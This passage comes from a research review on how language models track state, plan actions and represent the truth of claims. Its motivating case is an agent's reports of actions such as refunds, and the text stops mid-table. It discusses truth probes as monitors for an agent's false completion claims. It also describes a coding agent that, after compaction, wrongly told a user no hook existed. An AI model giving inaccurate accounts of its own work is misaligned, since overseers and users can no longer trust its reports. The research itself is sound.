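Tang and colleagues next traced how CodeLlama-13B handles each operation. For PUT they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They found four groups of heads, much like those in Llama-7B. They labelled the groups backwards from the answer, so the process starts with group D. In the example, the model finds the key as follows:

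| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Group D | The "1" in "Put the key into Box 1" | Bind the key to Box 1 by storing the key's position among the objects |
| Group C | The "1" in "Box 1 contains the" | Find the earlier "1" and collect the position stored there |
| Group B | The final "the" | Fetch the position from the "1" just before it |
| Group A | The final "the", in later layers | Find the object at that position and raise the score of "key" |

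The coin comes from the opening description, and the model finds it by a similar route. The two routes share some heads in groups A and B but few in groups C and D. When the researchers swapped groups of heads between the routes, performance held up best for group D, which suggests that both versions of group D bind objects to boxes. Both routes also pass positions along in the same format.

In effect, the model treats "Put the key into Box 1" as another line of description rather than updating its record of Box 1 to include the key. When asked about the box, it uses both the original description and this later line.

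### How a model removes an object

REMOVE can't work this way, because giving the model another place to look wouldn't stop it from finding the cup in the opening description. Tang and colleagues compared the score, or logit, that the model gave each object with and without a REMOVE sentence. Adding the sentence raised most objects' scores, but it raised the removed object's score least, so that object fell in the ranking. The removed object's score dropped relative to the others even when the question was about a different box, though by less.

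They suspected that the model attaches a "removed" tag to something in the sentence. Probes could tell whether an object was in a box, had left it or had never been there, and they could do this both at the word for the object ("cup") and at the box number ("2"). To find out which signal the model uses, the researchers erased the directions that the probes relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, erasing means replacing the hidden state h with

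h′ = h − (w·h)w

which makes w·h′ equal to zero, so the probe can no longer read anything along w. Erasing the tag at "cup" made the model name the cup again. Erasing it at "2" made no difference. The tag that controls the answer therefore marks the cup as removed without specifying the box.

Suppose the example ended with "Box 2 contains the". The model would use the opening description to find the rope and the cup, the tag would suppress "cup", and the model would answer "rope". That is correct, but only because the standard task never has two objects of the same kind. If there is only one cup, removing it from everywhere gives the same answer as removing it from Box 2. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 examples for each of three situations in which these two kinds of removal give different results.

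| Situation | Example | Object wrongly left out (CodeLlama-13B / Llama-3.1-70B) | Errors repaired by erasing the tag (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The coin is in Box 1. Remove the coin from Box 2. What is in Box 1? | 84% / 49% | 66% / 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | Boxes 1 and 2 each hold a cup. Remove the cup from Box 2. What is in Box 1? | 56% / 27% | 73% / 74% |
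| Object removed, then put back | Remove the coin from Box 1. Put the coin in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% / 1% | 24% / 50% |

The tag predicted errors that the original task had not revealed, and erasing it fixed many of them, which is good evidence for the tag. The repair worked less well in CodeLlama-13B when an object had been put back, probably because the model also has to work out which operation came last. Llama-3.1-70B made almost no errors of this kind, so its 50% repair rate is based on only a few cases. Its low error rate also suggests that larger models can override the tag or have a better method alongside it. Tang and colleagues could not trace the full circuit for REMOVE.

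### Swaps and old values

A study of swaps supports the idea that models wait for the question. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used texts in which two boxes exchange their contents. If Box 0 holds the lamp and Box 1 holds the coin, a model could rewrite both entries as soon as it reads the swap. Alternatively, it could leave the entries alone and redirect the question:

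ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, and ρ(k) = k for every other box

When asked about Box 0, the model would then look up entry 1 in the original description and find the coin. Oh and Demberg's patching experiments on four Gemma and Llama models support redirection. Patching just before the answer had a stronger effect than patching at the end of the swap sentence, and information about the object came directly from its original mention. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough for an accuracy of 0.89. The full model scored 1.00, so these results come from a model that can do the task.

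If models leave old entries in place, their errors should often be outdated values. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested whether models could report the latest value of a variable that had been given several values in turn. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the same variable. This is consistent with that explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the result concerns only the models' answers.

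### Decoding a story sentence by sentence

At first sight, Liu's 98.1% for object locations in stories contradicts all this, because it suggests that the full state is available after every sentence. But much of the work happened in the decoder, the program that Liu trained to read the hidden states. The decoder behind that score tracked people's locations and objects' holders, and then applied a fixed rule:

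- If someone is holding the object, its location is that person's location.
- If nobody is holding it, its location is the same as after the previous sentence.

If Mary carries a football into the garden, drops it and leaves, the rule keeps the football in the garden. The decoder also scored whole sequences of states. Leaving out a term for the starting state, the score of a sequence y was

score(y) = Σ u_t(y_t) + Σ [A(y_(t−1), y_t) + B_t(y_(t−1), y_t)]

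Here y_t could be Mary's location after sentence t, and u_t measures how well the hidden state for that sentence fits each possible location. A describes how common each change is in general, and B_t adjusts this for the current sentence. For example, B_t can favour a change to the garden after "Mary went to the garden" and no change after a sentence about John. The decoder then picks the sequence of locations with the highest score.

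| Decoder | Object locations correct |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, predicts object locations directly | 42.0% |
| Small network with A and B_t, predicts object locations directly | 51.5% |
| Small network, predicts people and holders, without A or B_t | 46.2% |
| Same network with A | 67.4% |
| Same network with A and B_t | 98.1% |
| Same decoder with A and B_t, but given only the current sentence's input embeddings | 98.5% |

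In the last row, the decoder did just as well with input embeddings as with hidden states from the middle of Qwen2.5-7B. Input embeddings precede any attention step, so they contain no information from earlier sentences. The decoder needs only information about what happened in the current sentence, and it stores the rest itself. It didn't need later sentences to score well either, since a version that used only the sentences so far scored 97.3%. Liu accepts that the 98.1% therefore doesn't show that the language model maintains the state.

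The weaker decoders are more informative about the model. The small network, reading one hidden state at a time, identified people's locations only 50.9% of the time and objects' holders 74.6%. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' results for the boxes. The model encodes each event where the text describes it, but little of the accumulated state is readable at the end of each sentence.

### Why toy models behave differently

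Transformers, the type of network behind all these models, can learn to compute an up-to-date state at every step. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained or fine-tuned models to read a sequence of permutations, which are reorderings of a fixed set of objects, and output the new arrangement after each one.

The models learned to combine neighbouring reorderings in a hierarchy. The first layer merges them in pairs, the next merges pairs into fours, and the next merges fours into eights. After layer ℓ, the hidden state at position t covers the last 2^ℓ reorderings:

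h_(t,ℓ) = a_(t−2^ℓ+1) … a_t

Eight reorderings therefore need only three layers. Some models used a variant that first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. These models arrived at the current arrangement at every position, but they too did not simulate the reorderings one at a time.

Two differences from the box task probably explain this. First, the training required the current arrangement after every step, whereas ordinary text rarely requires the contents of every box after every sentence. Second, as Tang and colleagues emphasise, box texts name the objects, so a model can usually answer by looking up the right mention of a word such as "key". A reordering such as "42315" names no object, and no single earlier token contains the answer.

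### Answering without a "done" marker

A model may therefore answer a customer's question about a refund correctly without keeping a persistent internal record that the refund was issued. At the end of a log of 20 actions, a probe might find no sign that order A was refunded, but the model could still go back to the relevant entries and work out the answer once a question mentions order A. A failed probe at an arbitrary point in the log is thus weak evidence that the model lacks the information. A better test would probe the hidden state when the agent is about to report on order A. The same caution applies when probing for other information, such as the current state of a program the agent is editing.

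Working out the state on demand is more error-prone when the latest mention of it doesn't contain the answer. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested agents that had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. The agents occasionally received a message that a file's lock had been switched, without its new setting, so they had to combine the starting value with every later change. When Qwen3-8B acted without written reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned in writing first.

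Mouseli and Moayedi also asked Qwen3-8B directly whether files were locked. When it answered without reasoning, it was less reliable after a lock had been switched and tended to give the outdated value. Giving the model an accurate table of the locks did not help as much as letting it reason, so access to the correct state did not guarantee a safe action.

None of the texts in these tasks reports a failed attempt. Kim and Schuster's generator allowed only valid operations, and the stories describe moves that succeed. "Remove the cup from Box 2" is grammatically a command, but the scoring assumes that someone carried it out. The closest case is the removal of an object from the wrong box, which should have no effect. CodeLlama-13B treated it as a real removal 84% of the time, but the text never mentions a failure, and a person might assume that the writer had named the wrong box.

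A proper test would include sentences like "Sam tried to remove the cup from Box 2, but the lid was stuck." The model cannot attend to later words, so its hidden state at "cup" would be the same whether or not the lid opened. If the model had already tagged the cup as removed, it would have to cancel or override the tag after reading about the lid. Similarly, an agent's refund call names the order before the payment system replies, so any tag formed at the call would be the same whether the refund went through or silently failed. These experiments do not test whether the reply would correct the tag.

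## How models represent a planned action, and what remains of the plan afterwards

Before an agent sends a refund call, its hidden states may already contain a plan to send it. Researchers have looked for such plans mostly in much smaller tasks, such as choosing between "a" and "an" or finding a rhyme, where they can check each step.

### When a prediction counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning, which is planning that a model does not write out, by two causal conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that

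- causes the model to produce that word or concept later on (forward planning), and
- causes the model to write words beforehand that lead up to it (backward planning).

When a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", it may have planned "accountant" before writing "an". If so, that plan should be the reason it wrote "an" instead of "a", which would be backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later, which would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning.

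A probe that predicts a later word establishes neither condition, since the model may never use what the probe reads. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict several of the coming numbers, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan. A probe might also predict a refund call while a customer service agent is still looking up the order, just because the customer's message asked for a refund. It would be better evidence of a plan if suppressing the model's representation of the refund also stopped it from looking up the order.

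Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned a similar idea into a test. They look for a component of the hidden states that directly raises the score of a later word, and suppress it early. If this removes the later word and changes both the next word and at least one word in between, they call it planning. If suppressing the component has an effect only immediately before the later word, they call it improvisation.

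### Plans of a few words

To find representations of planned words, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that learn to reproduce what a model's MLPs do. A transcoder takes an MLP's input h and computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), then output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

where f is a simple non-linear function and the W and b terms are learned. Training keeps most entries of z at zero for any given input. Each entry is called a feature, and ideally it responds to a single concept, such as accountants.

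The researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All were right in more than 80% of cases that called for "a", but this means little because "a" is much more common. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model was right in more than 80% of the cases that called for "an".

Setting features such as "accountant" to zero made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed the task. The researchers repeated the intervention with all other features held fixed, to check whether the features' vectors merely happened to point towards "an", which would not require planning. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate features, such as those that prepare the model to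 write an article.

These plans reach only two words ahead. Rhyming couplets allow longer plans, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line's. Nainani and colleagues describe earlier work at Anthropic in which Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model started that line. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed them, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, so the planned rhyme had shaped the words before it.

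Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model, completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no component passed the planning test. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has the index 1 in Python. Suppressing features for the "1" that would appear later made the model close a bracket where it would have written a comma, and the resulting program failed its test. Because the model planned in some tasks and improvised in similar ones, there may be no single answer to whether it plans.

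Hanna and Ameisen found that models choose a rhyme in advance (forward planning), but found no clear evidence that they choose the preceding words to lead up to it (backward planning). Qwen-3 14B rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words before the new rhyme also changed, but they didn't lead up to it any better. With the steering still on, the model was as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original line as from the changed one.

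### Where the plan sits

A model that has to rhyme with "fright" doesn't need to store a plan, because attention can return to "fright" in the earlier text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families instead carry the rhyme forward to the line break, the token between the two rhyming lines.

Linear probes could often predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the word appeared. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequency. The researchers measured how concentrated the information was at the line break by subtracting the accuracy of a probe at the next token from the accuracy of the probe at the line break. In Gemma-3, this difference grew from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. In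 the other two model families, only the largest models showed a clear difference.

Activation patching gave different results. Ma and Rui copied in hidden states from a couplet with another rhyme and checked whether the output switched to that rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break switched the rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer. In early layers the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line, but around layer 30 this dependence shifted to the line break. Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, while patching the last word of the first line worked well throughout.

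| Model | Rhyme represented before the second line? | Does changing it there change the rhyme? | Does it shape the words before the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-3 14B | Yes | Often | Not clearly |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Not at the line break | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Not at the line break | Not tested |

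Larger size helps but doesn't alone determine whether a model relies on the line break, since a model with 27 billion parameters does and Llama-3.1-70B does not. The probes alone would have suggested that all three of the largest models had stored a plan there. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B seem to use the earlier text to find the rhyme when they have to produce it, much as models retrieve the contents of a box only when asked about it.

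### The next moves of an agent

An agent's plan can span several actions, each of which changes what the agent sees next. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b to walk through text grids to a goal, one move at a time. They trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from the hidden states at three tokens, taken either just before the model began its written reasoning or just after it finished.

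The decoder was a small transformer, more powerful than a linear probe. It predicted all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use its guess about one move to work out the next. The best version, with two layers, predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from hidden states after reasoning and 41.5% from those before, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy fell quickly for longer plans, to at best 7.3% for getting five moves in a row right and 3.8% for seven. Both of these results came from hidden states before reasoning, which were worse than those after reasoning for predicting up to four moves but better for five or more.

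Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the whole route to the next step. Before reasoning, five correct moves in a row were also more common than independent guesses would produce (0.415^5, or about 1.2%). However, routes through a grid often continue in a straight line. A decoder that had learned this pattern would get several moves right together without finding a plan in the hidden states, and the comparison with independent guesses does not rule this out.

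Arghal and colleagues note that after reasoning, the model's own probability for its next move approaches 1, so it had nearly always decided. The decoder's 66.5% accuracy on those three tokens therefore doesn't measure how settled the model was. A text baseline would be useful here too, because the written reasoning may name the chosen move.

Editing the hidden states at these tokens one layer at a time didn't change the model's moves. Patching worked only when the researchers changed all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token immediately before the move.

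### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues used the same model in their grid with a key and a door, where the moment of decision is easier to see. They interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. On average, the probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model's preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the model stated its choice explicitly in the reasoning, and in nearly all of them its preference had settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

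So for much of its reasoning, the model had a planned action that it had not yet stated. The written reasoning still affected its choice. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model one grid with partial reasoning from another, it put 60% to 67% of its probability on the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 13% to 17% on the move that matched the grid. Editing the hidden states had far less effect than editing the text, as their earlier steering results showed.

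They also measured whether the model's moves fit its own picture of the grid. Probes estimate how likely the model thinks each state is, where a state consists of the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. A second calculation infers from the model's past choices how much it values reaching each state. The belief-action gap is then

R = max over a′ of E[value after a′] − E[value after a]

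where a is the move the model made, a′ ranges over all possible moves, and E is the average over the states that the probes consider possible. For example, suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the agent is in one cell and a 30% chance that it is in another. Moving right would be worth 1 from the first cell and 0 from the second, and moving up would be worth 0.2 and 0.9. The averages are 0.70 for right and 0.41 for up. If the agent moves up, the gap is 0.29.

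Across 3,194 decisions, the gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probes became less certain about the state. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring actions closer to beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. However, they inferred the values separately before and after reasoning, and these values correctly predicted only 29.2% of unseen moves before and 45.2% after. With four possible moves, the earlier figure is barely better than chance. Part of the fall in the gap could therefore come from better estimates of the values instead of better decisions.

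Three cases are easier to interpret. In each, the model chose a direction blocked by a wall, even though it correctly reported that the wall was in the way when asked directly.

### Programs that an agent has not written yet

Coding agents are a harder test because they work on the same program for dozens of steps. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on real software projects. After every edit, the researchers checked whether the program parsed, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether anything that had worked was now broken. They trained linear probes on the models' hidden states to predict these properties, both for the current program and for the program up to 50 steps later.

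For the current program, the best probe for passing all tests reached an AUROC of 0.83. Probes trained on one of the two benchmarks also worked on the other, with a modest loss of accuracy. For later versions of the program, the scores fell steadily. The approximate results for Laguna-XS.2 on passing all tests were:

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
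| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues claim that the agents anticipate their programs up to about 25 steps ahead. Little signal remains at 50 steps, the longest distance tested.

Even the 25-step claim is stronger than the evidence. A program keeps its label until the next edit, and the median run had 52 steps but only two edits. The program may therefore be unchanged 25 steps later, in which case a probe that detected only its current state would appear to predict the future. The programs also start out failing some tests, so a probe could gain accuracy just by telling early steps from late ones. The researchers checked their probes against randomly shuffled labels, which addresses neither problem. They also did not intervene on the hidden states, and they acknowledge that their results don't show whether the agents use this information.

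A more informative comparison would use only steps at which the program still fails. If a probe could predict which of these programs the agent would later fix, it would be detecting something about the future that the current state doesn't reveal. Adding steps at which the agent had already made the fix would then show whether the model represents future fixes differently from completed ones.

### A word that the model did not choose

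The grid and coding experiments read plans before the model acts, but they don't show whether any part of a plan remains available afterwards. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, for example, each prompt shows the current state but not the agent's earlier moves, so the model can't look back at what it intended on the previous move.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this for the simplest possible action, saying a word. The experiment used several Claude models from Anthropic and went as follows:

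1. The model reads a sentence and an instruction to say what word comes to mind.
2. The researcher fills in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

The models typically said the inserted word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test while adding a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence, before the inserted word. The vector was the model's activation when it was asked to talk about bread, minus its average activation for 100 other words. With the vector added, the model more often said it had meant the word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which are now well behind the best models.

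In the "bread" example, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word and made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. It then called the reason bizarre and backed away from it. Lindsey did not count such answers as disowning the word, so the measured effect includes some partial acceptances.

Lindsey's controls support the result. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so a disturbance of the hidden states alone doesn't explain it. Injecting "bread" only after the inserted word also did not make the model accept the word. The text was the same in every condition, so a model that judged the word from the text alone would have given the same answer each time. The real model's answer must therefore depend partly on hidden states from before the word appeared.

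### Memory of an intention or a check of fit

On one reading, those earlier hidden states contain the model's intention. The model prepares an answer while reading the sentence, and when asked about the inserted word, it checks whether that word matches the answer it had prepared. The injected vector would then plant a false intention. Lindsey took the vector from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread, which supports this reading.

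Alternatively, the model may only check how well the word fits what came before. Injecting "bread" at the sentence could make it seem to be about bread, so "bread" would look like a natural answer even if the model had never prepared it. Lindsey proposes a similar explanation, in which attention heads compare the word with the model's earlier predictions and measure how likely it was. Since a language model writes by sampling from its predictions, Lindsey regards these predictions as the model's intentions.

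The controls don't distinguish the two readings, because both predict that the vector must match the word and come before it. Two further tests could distinguish them. In the first, "bread" and "butter" would fit a sentence equally well, but the model would have clearly settled on "butter". If "bread" were then inserted, the model should disown it if it remembers its intention, but accept it if it checks fit. The second test would use unlikely words that the model really did sample. A model that checks fit would wrongly disown some of them.

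On present evidence, the check of fit is the safer reading because it explains the results with fewer assumed mechanisms. Such a check could still help an agent notice that someone had inserted a refund call it was unlikely to make. But it would not help when the agent meant to make a refund call and the call failed. In the word experiment, saying the word completes the action, so the model never has to distinguish attempting the action from succeeding at it.

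### What the replications tested

Later studies have mostly followed up a different experiment by Lindsey, in which a researcher tells the model that they may inject a thought and asks whether it notices one. Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its usable answers and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model reported an injection when no concept had been injected.

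The models were much worse at naming the concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without being able to identify it. Some of the detections are doubtful because injection also made Qwen agree with strange claims. At one setting where its detection rate was higher, it still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

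In one variation, which resembles the "bread" test, they replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of a concept, such as "Bread", and then asked about injected thoughts. The models still never reported an injection when there was none, and when there was one, the inserted word helped them name the concept more than it helped them notice it. But the researchers didn't ask whether the model had meant to say the word, so this does not replicate the experiment on disowned words.

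The conclusion about content may not carry over to that experiment. In Lindsey's test, the injected concept had to match the inserted word, which a general detector of unusual activity would not explain. In Claude Opus 4.1, the effect for disowned words also peaked slightly past the middle layer, while the effect for injected thoughts peaked about two-thirds of the way through, so the two probably rely on different mechanisms.

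### When a summary replaces the plan

An agent can use its earlier hidden states only while the text that produced them is still in its context. In long tasks, the software around the model often replaces older parts of the conversation with shorter text, a process developers call compaction. The model then computes new hidden states from the shorter text and loses any part of the plan that can't be recovered from it.

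*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) studies a case in which losing the record of a decision changed an agent's course. A coding agent running on Qwen3.8-27B had to find out why text copied from a terminal contained unwanted line breaks. It found a way to intercept the copying and recorded in its private reasoning that it would use it. Compaction removed that reasoning before the agent had written any of the code. The agent then built a workaround and told the user that the copying function "has no hook", meaning no place where an extension could intercept it, although it had found one earlier.

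The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction and counted how often the agent kept to its original approach.

| What happened to the history | Runs that kept the original approach |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| The agent's own messages kept word for word, with a tool for searching the full history, including reasoning | 24 of 35 |
| The same, but the tool could not return the agent's reasoning | 40 of 70 |
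| Short mechanical digest | 12 of 35 |
| Summary written by the model (the default) | 13 of 35 |

The agent often kept to its plan even when it could not recover the reasoning that stated it. Woolford and Suzuki suggest that it could infer the plan from its own earlier messages and actions, much as an outside observer would. In their exploratory reading of the transcripts, agents that recognised their earlier intention before returning to the relevant code mostly kept their approach, while agents that had to work everything out again from the code often abandoned theirs.

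A summary can also attribute to the agent a conclusion it never reached. When the researchers continued the same session with GPT-6.1 Terra, every default summary described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copying. The agent returned to the original approach in 0 of 20 runs with these summaries and 14 of 20 when it kept its own messages. Terra's reasoning is hidden, so it isn't clear how much the agents trusted the summary, but they had little reason to doubt it. A model asked about an inserted "bread" still has the hidden states from before the word, but an agent continuing from a summary no longer has the states that could have contradicted it.

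The researchers chose this single coding task because the agent had lost its plan there, so the rates are little guide to how often compaction causes such losses. Still, what survived in these runs depended heavily on what was stated or implied in the remaining text. If a summary included "refunded order A" when the agent had only decided to refund it, the record would show the planned action as completed, and the agent would have to check the database to discover the error.

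### The same action before and after

None of these experiments compares how one model represents the same action when it is planned and after it is completed. The studies of rhymes, grids and programs examine what the model will do, while the "bread" experiment examines a word already in the text. They also use different models and methods, so their results can't be combined to make that comparison.

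Robotics offers a partial exception. In *Act with Intent*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) trained robot-control models to form an internal representation of a movement's purpose, using another model's interpretation of recorded demonstrations as the target. They report that this representation captures both the movement's aim and how far the movement has progressed. Because the models were trained to form it, the result is only weak evidence of what language models develop without such training. Progress through a movement also differs from success, since a robot can finish reaching for a cup and miss it.

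To make this comparison in a language model agent, a researcher could extend the earlier example of orders A and B to a customer who wants both refunded. In one transcript, the agent has refunded order A, the database shows the refund, and the agent is about to refund order B. In the other, the orders are swapped. The researcher would read the hidden states just before the agent's next action. A probe for "order A has been refunded" would have to give opposite answers in the two transcripts, and so would a probe for "the agent is going to refund order A". A third transcript would separate an attempted refund from a completed one. In it, the call for order A has failed without an error message, and a database check shows that the order is still open.

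The researcher could then copy the state for order A from the transcript where the order is refunded into the one where the refund is only planned. If the agent skipped the refund and told the customer it was done, the copied state would be marking the action as completed. If the agent still sent the refund call, the probe might have found a difference that the model doesn't use when deciding what to do next.

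## Whether truth probes work on statements about completed actions

A truth probe would be more general than a probe for "order A has been refunded", which is useful only for refunds. If a model's hidden states separate true sentences from false ones, a researcher could add "I refunded order A" or "I updated all twelve files" to a transcript and check whether the probe classifies the sentence as true or false.

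### How to find a truth direction

Researchers start with short statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The model reads each statement, and they save the hidden state at one layer, usually at the final token, since that token can draw on the whole sentence. The simplest truth direction is the difference between two averages:

θ = m_true − m_false

Here m_true and m_false are the average hidden states of the true and false statements. To score a new statement with hidden state h, researchers subtract the average m of all the training statements and compute

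p = sigmoid(θ·(h − m))

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Two true statements give (3, 1) and (1, 3), and two false ones give (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The averages are (2, 2) and (0, 0), so θ = (2, 2) and m = (1, 1). A new statement at (2, 1) gives a product of 2 and p = 0.88, so the probe classifies it as true, while one at (0, 1) gives −2 and p = 0.12, so the probe classifies it as false.

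Logistic regression, the method used for the linear probes described earlier, can give a different direction from θ because θ does not depend on how the numbers in a hidden state vary together.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked that such probes don't create the direction themselves. Four types of probe had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, while all four reached 1.0 on the trained model.

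### Early probes and the problem of negation

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from hidden states. Their probes beat the model's own predictions, but the scores also correlated with sentence length and word frequency, as Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) recount in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. Burns and colleagues did without labels. They paired each statement with its negation and trained a probe to minimise

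L = [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the hidden states of the two versions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second rules out the useless answer of 0.5 for both. Critics later showed that probes for features other than truth can meet these conditions equally well. Marks and Tegmark returned to labels and used the difference of averages on simple, uncontroversial statements. When they moved hidden states along the resulting direction, the model became more likely to call a false statement true.

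Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes built by Azaria and Mitchell and by Burns and colleagues failed on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." A probe that fails on such statements may detect only whether "Paris" and "Australia" belong together. Their objection was to the probes, and they write in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a post about their work, that whether language models have beliefs at all is "largely an empirical matter".

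Bao and colleagues replied that the problem was mostly in the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes transferred on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The trend is clear, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a weak standard for a detector.

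How well a truth probe works also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, probes trained this way worked on both kinds of statement. At layer 12, a direction that reverses under negation and one that does not each explained about a third of the truth-related variation, and the second became dominant only in later layers. Bao and colleagues had probed Llama-3.1-8B at about layer 12, so the failures they found for this model on two topics may partly reflect their choice of layer.

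### Layers, instructions and counting

Poulis and colleagues varied how much work a model must do to judge a statement.

| Type of statement | Example | Layers where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One or two facts | "The city of Paris is in France." | Early to middle |
| Counting over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Early to middle |
| Counting over five cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | Late |
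| Arithmetic | "37 + 15 = 52." | Late |

For simple factual statements, the truth direction for bare sentences was almost at right angles to the direction for the same sentences placed between the instructions "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". Differently worded instructions produced similar directions. Dropping the word "Answer" moved the direction back close to the one for bare sentences, so it may matter whether the model is about to give a verdict. A probe fitted to sentences that a model is checking could therefore misclassify the same sentences in an agent's report to a customer.

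The largest failures were on counting statements. A probe trained on two-city counting scored 0.57 on five-city counting, close to chance, while a probe trained on five-city counting scored 0.82 on new examples of the same kind. The model's activations therefore held some information about the truth of the harder statements, but not along the direction that worked for easier ones. In tests with three and four cities, accuracy fell at three and hardly changed after that. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can judge two-city statements without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country. They also note that harder statements were longer, which could account for part of the drop, and that their largest model had only 9 billion parameters.

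### "I updated all twelve files"

An agent's claim that it updated all twelve files differs from "Paris is in France" because the evidence for it has to come from the transcript, not from the model's training. Its truth also changes during the run. The claim is false after eleven files, becomes true after the twelfth, and is misleading at best if a later command restores an old version of one of them.

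Twelve is also well past the point where the counting probes became less accurate. "All twelve" may be easier to judge than "exactly two", though, because the model only has to find one missed file to know the claim is false. One missed file isn't enough to judge "I updated nine of the twelve files". For both claims, the relevant evidence is spread over the whole transcript. In the box task, Tang and colleagues found that the final token encoded the contents of the queried box but not those of the others, whereas "all twelve" depends on every file.

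Even for one file, the truth of a sentence depends on its verb form as well as on the moment.

| Moment | "I will update settings.py" | "I tried to update settings.py" | "I updated settings.py" |
|---|---|---|---|
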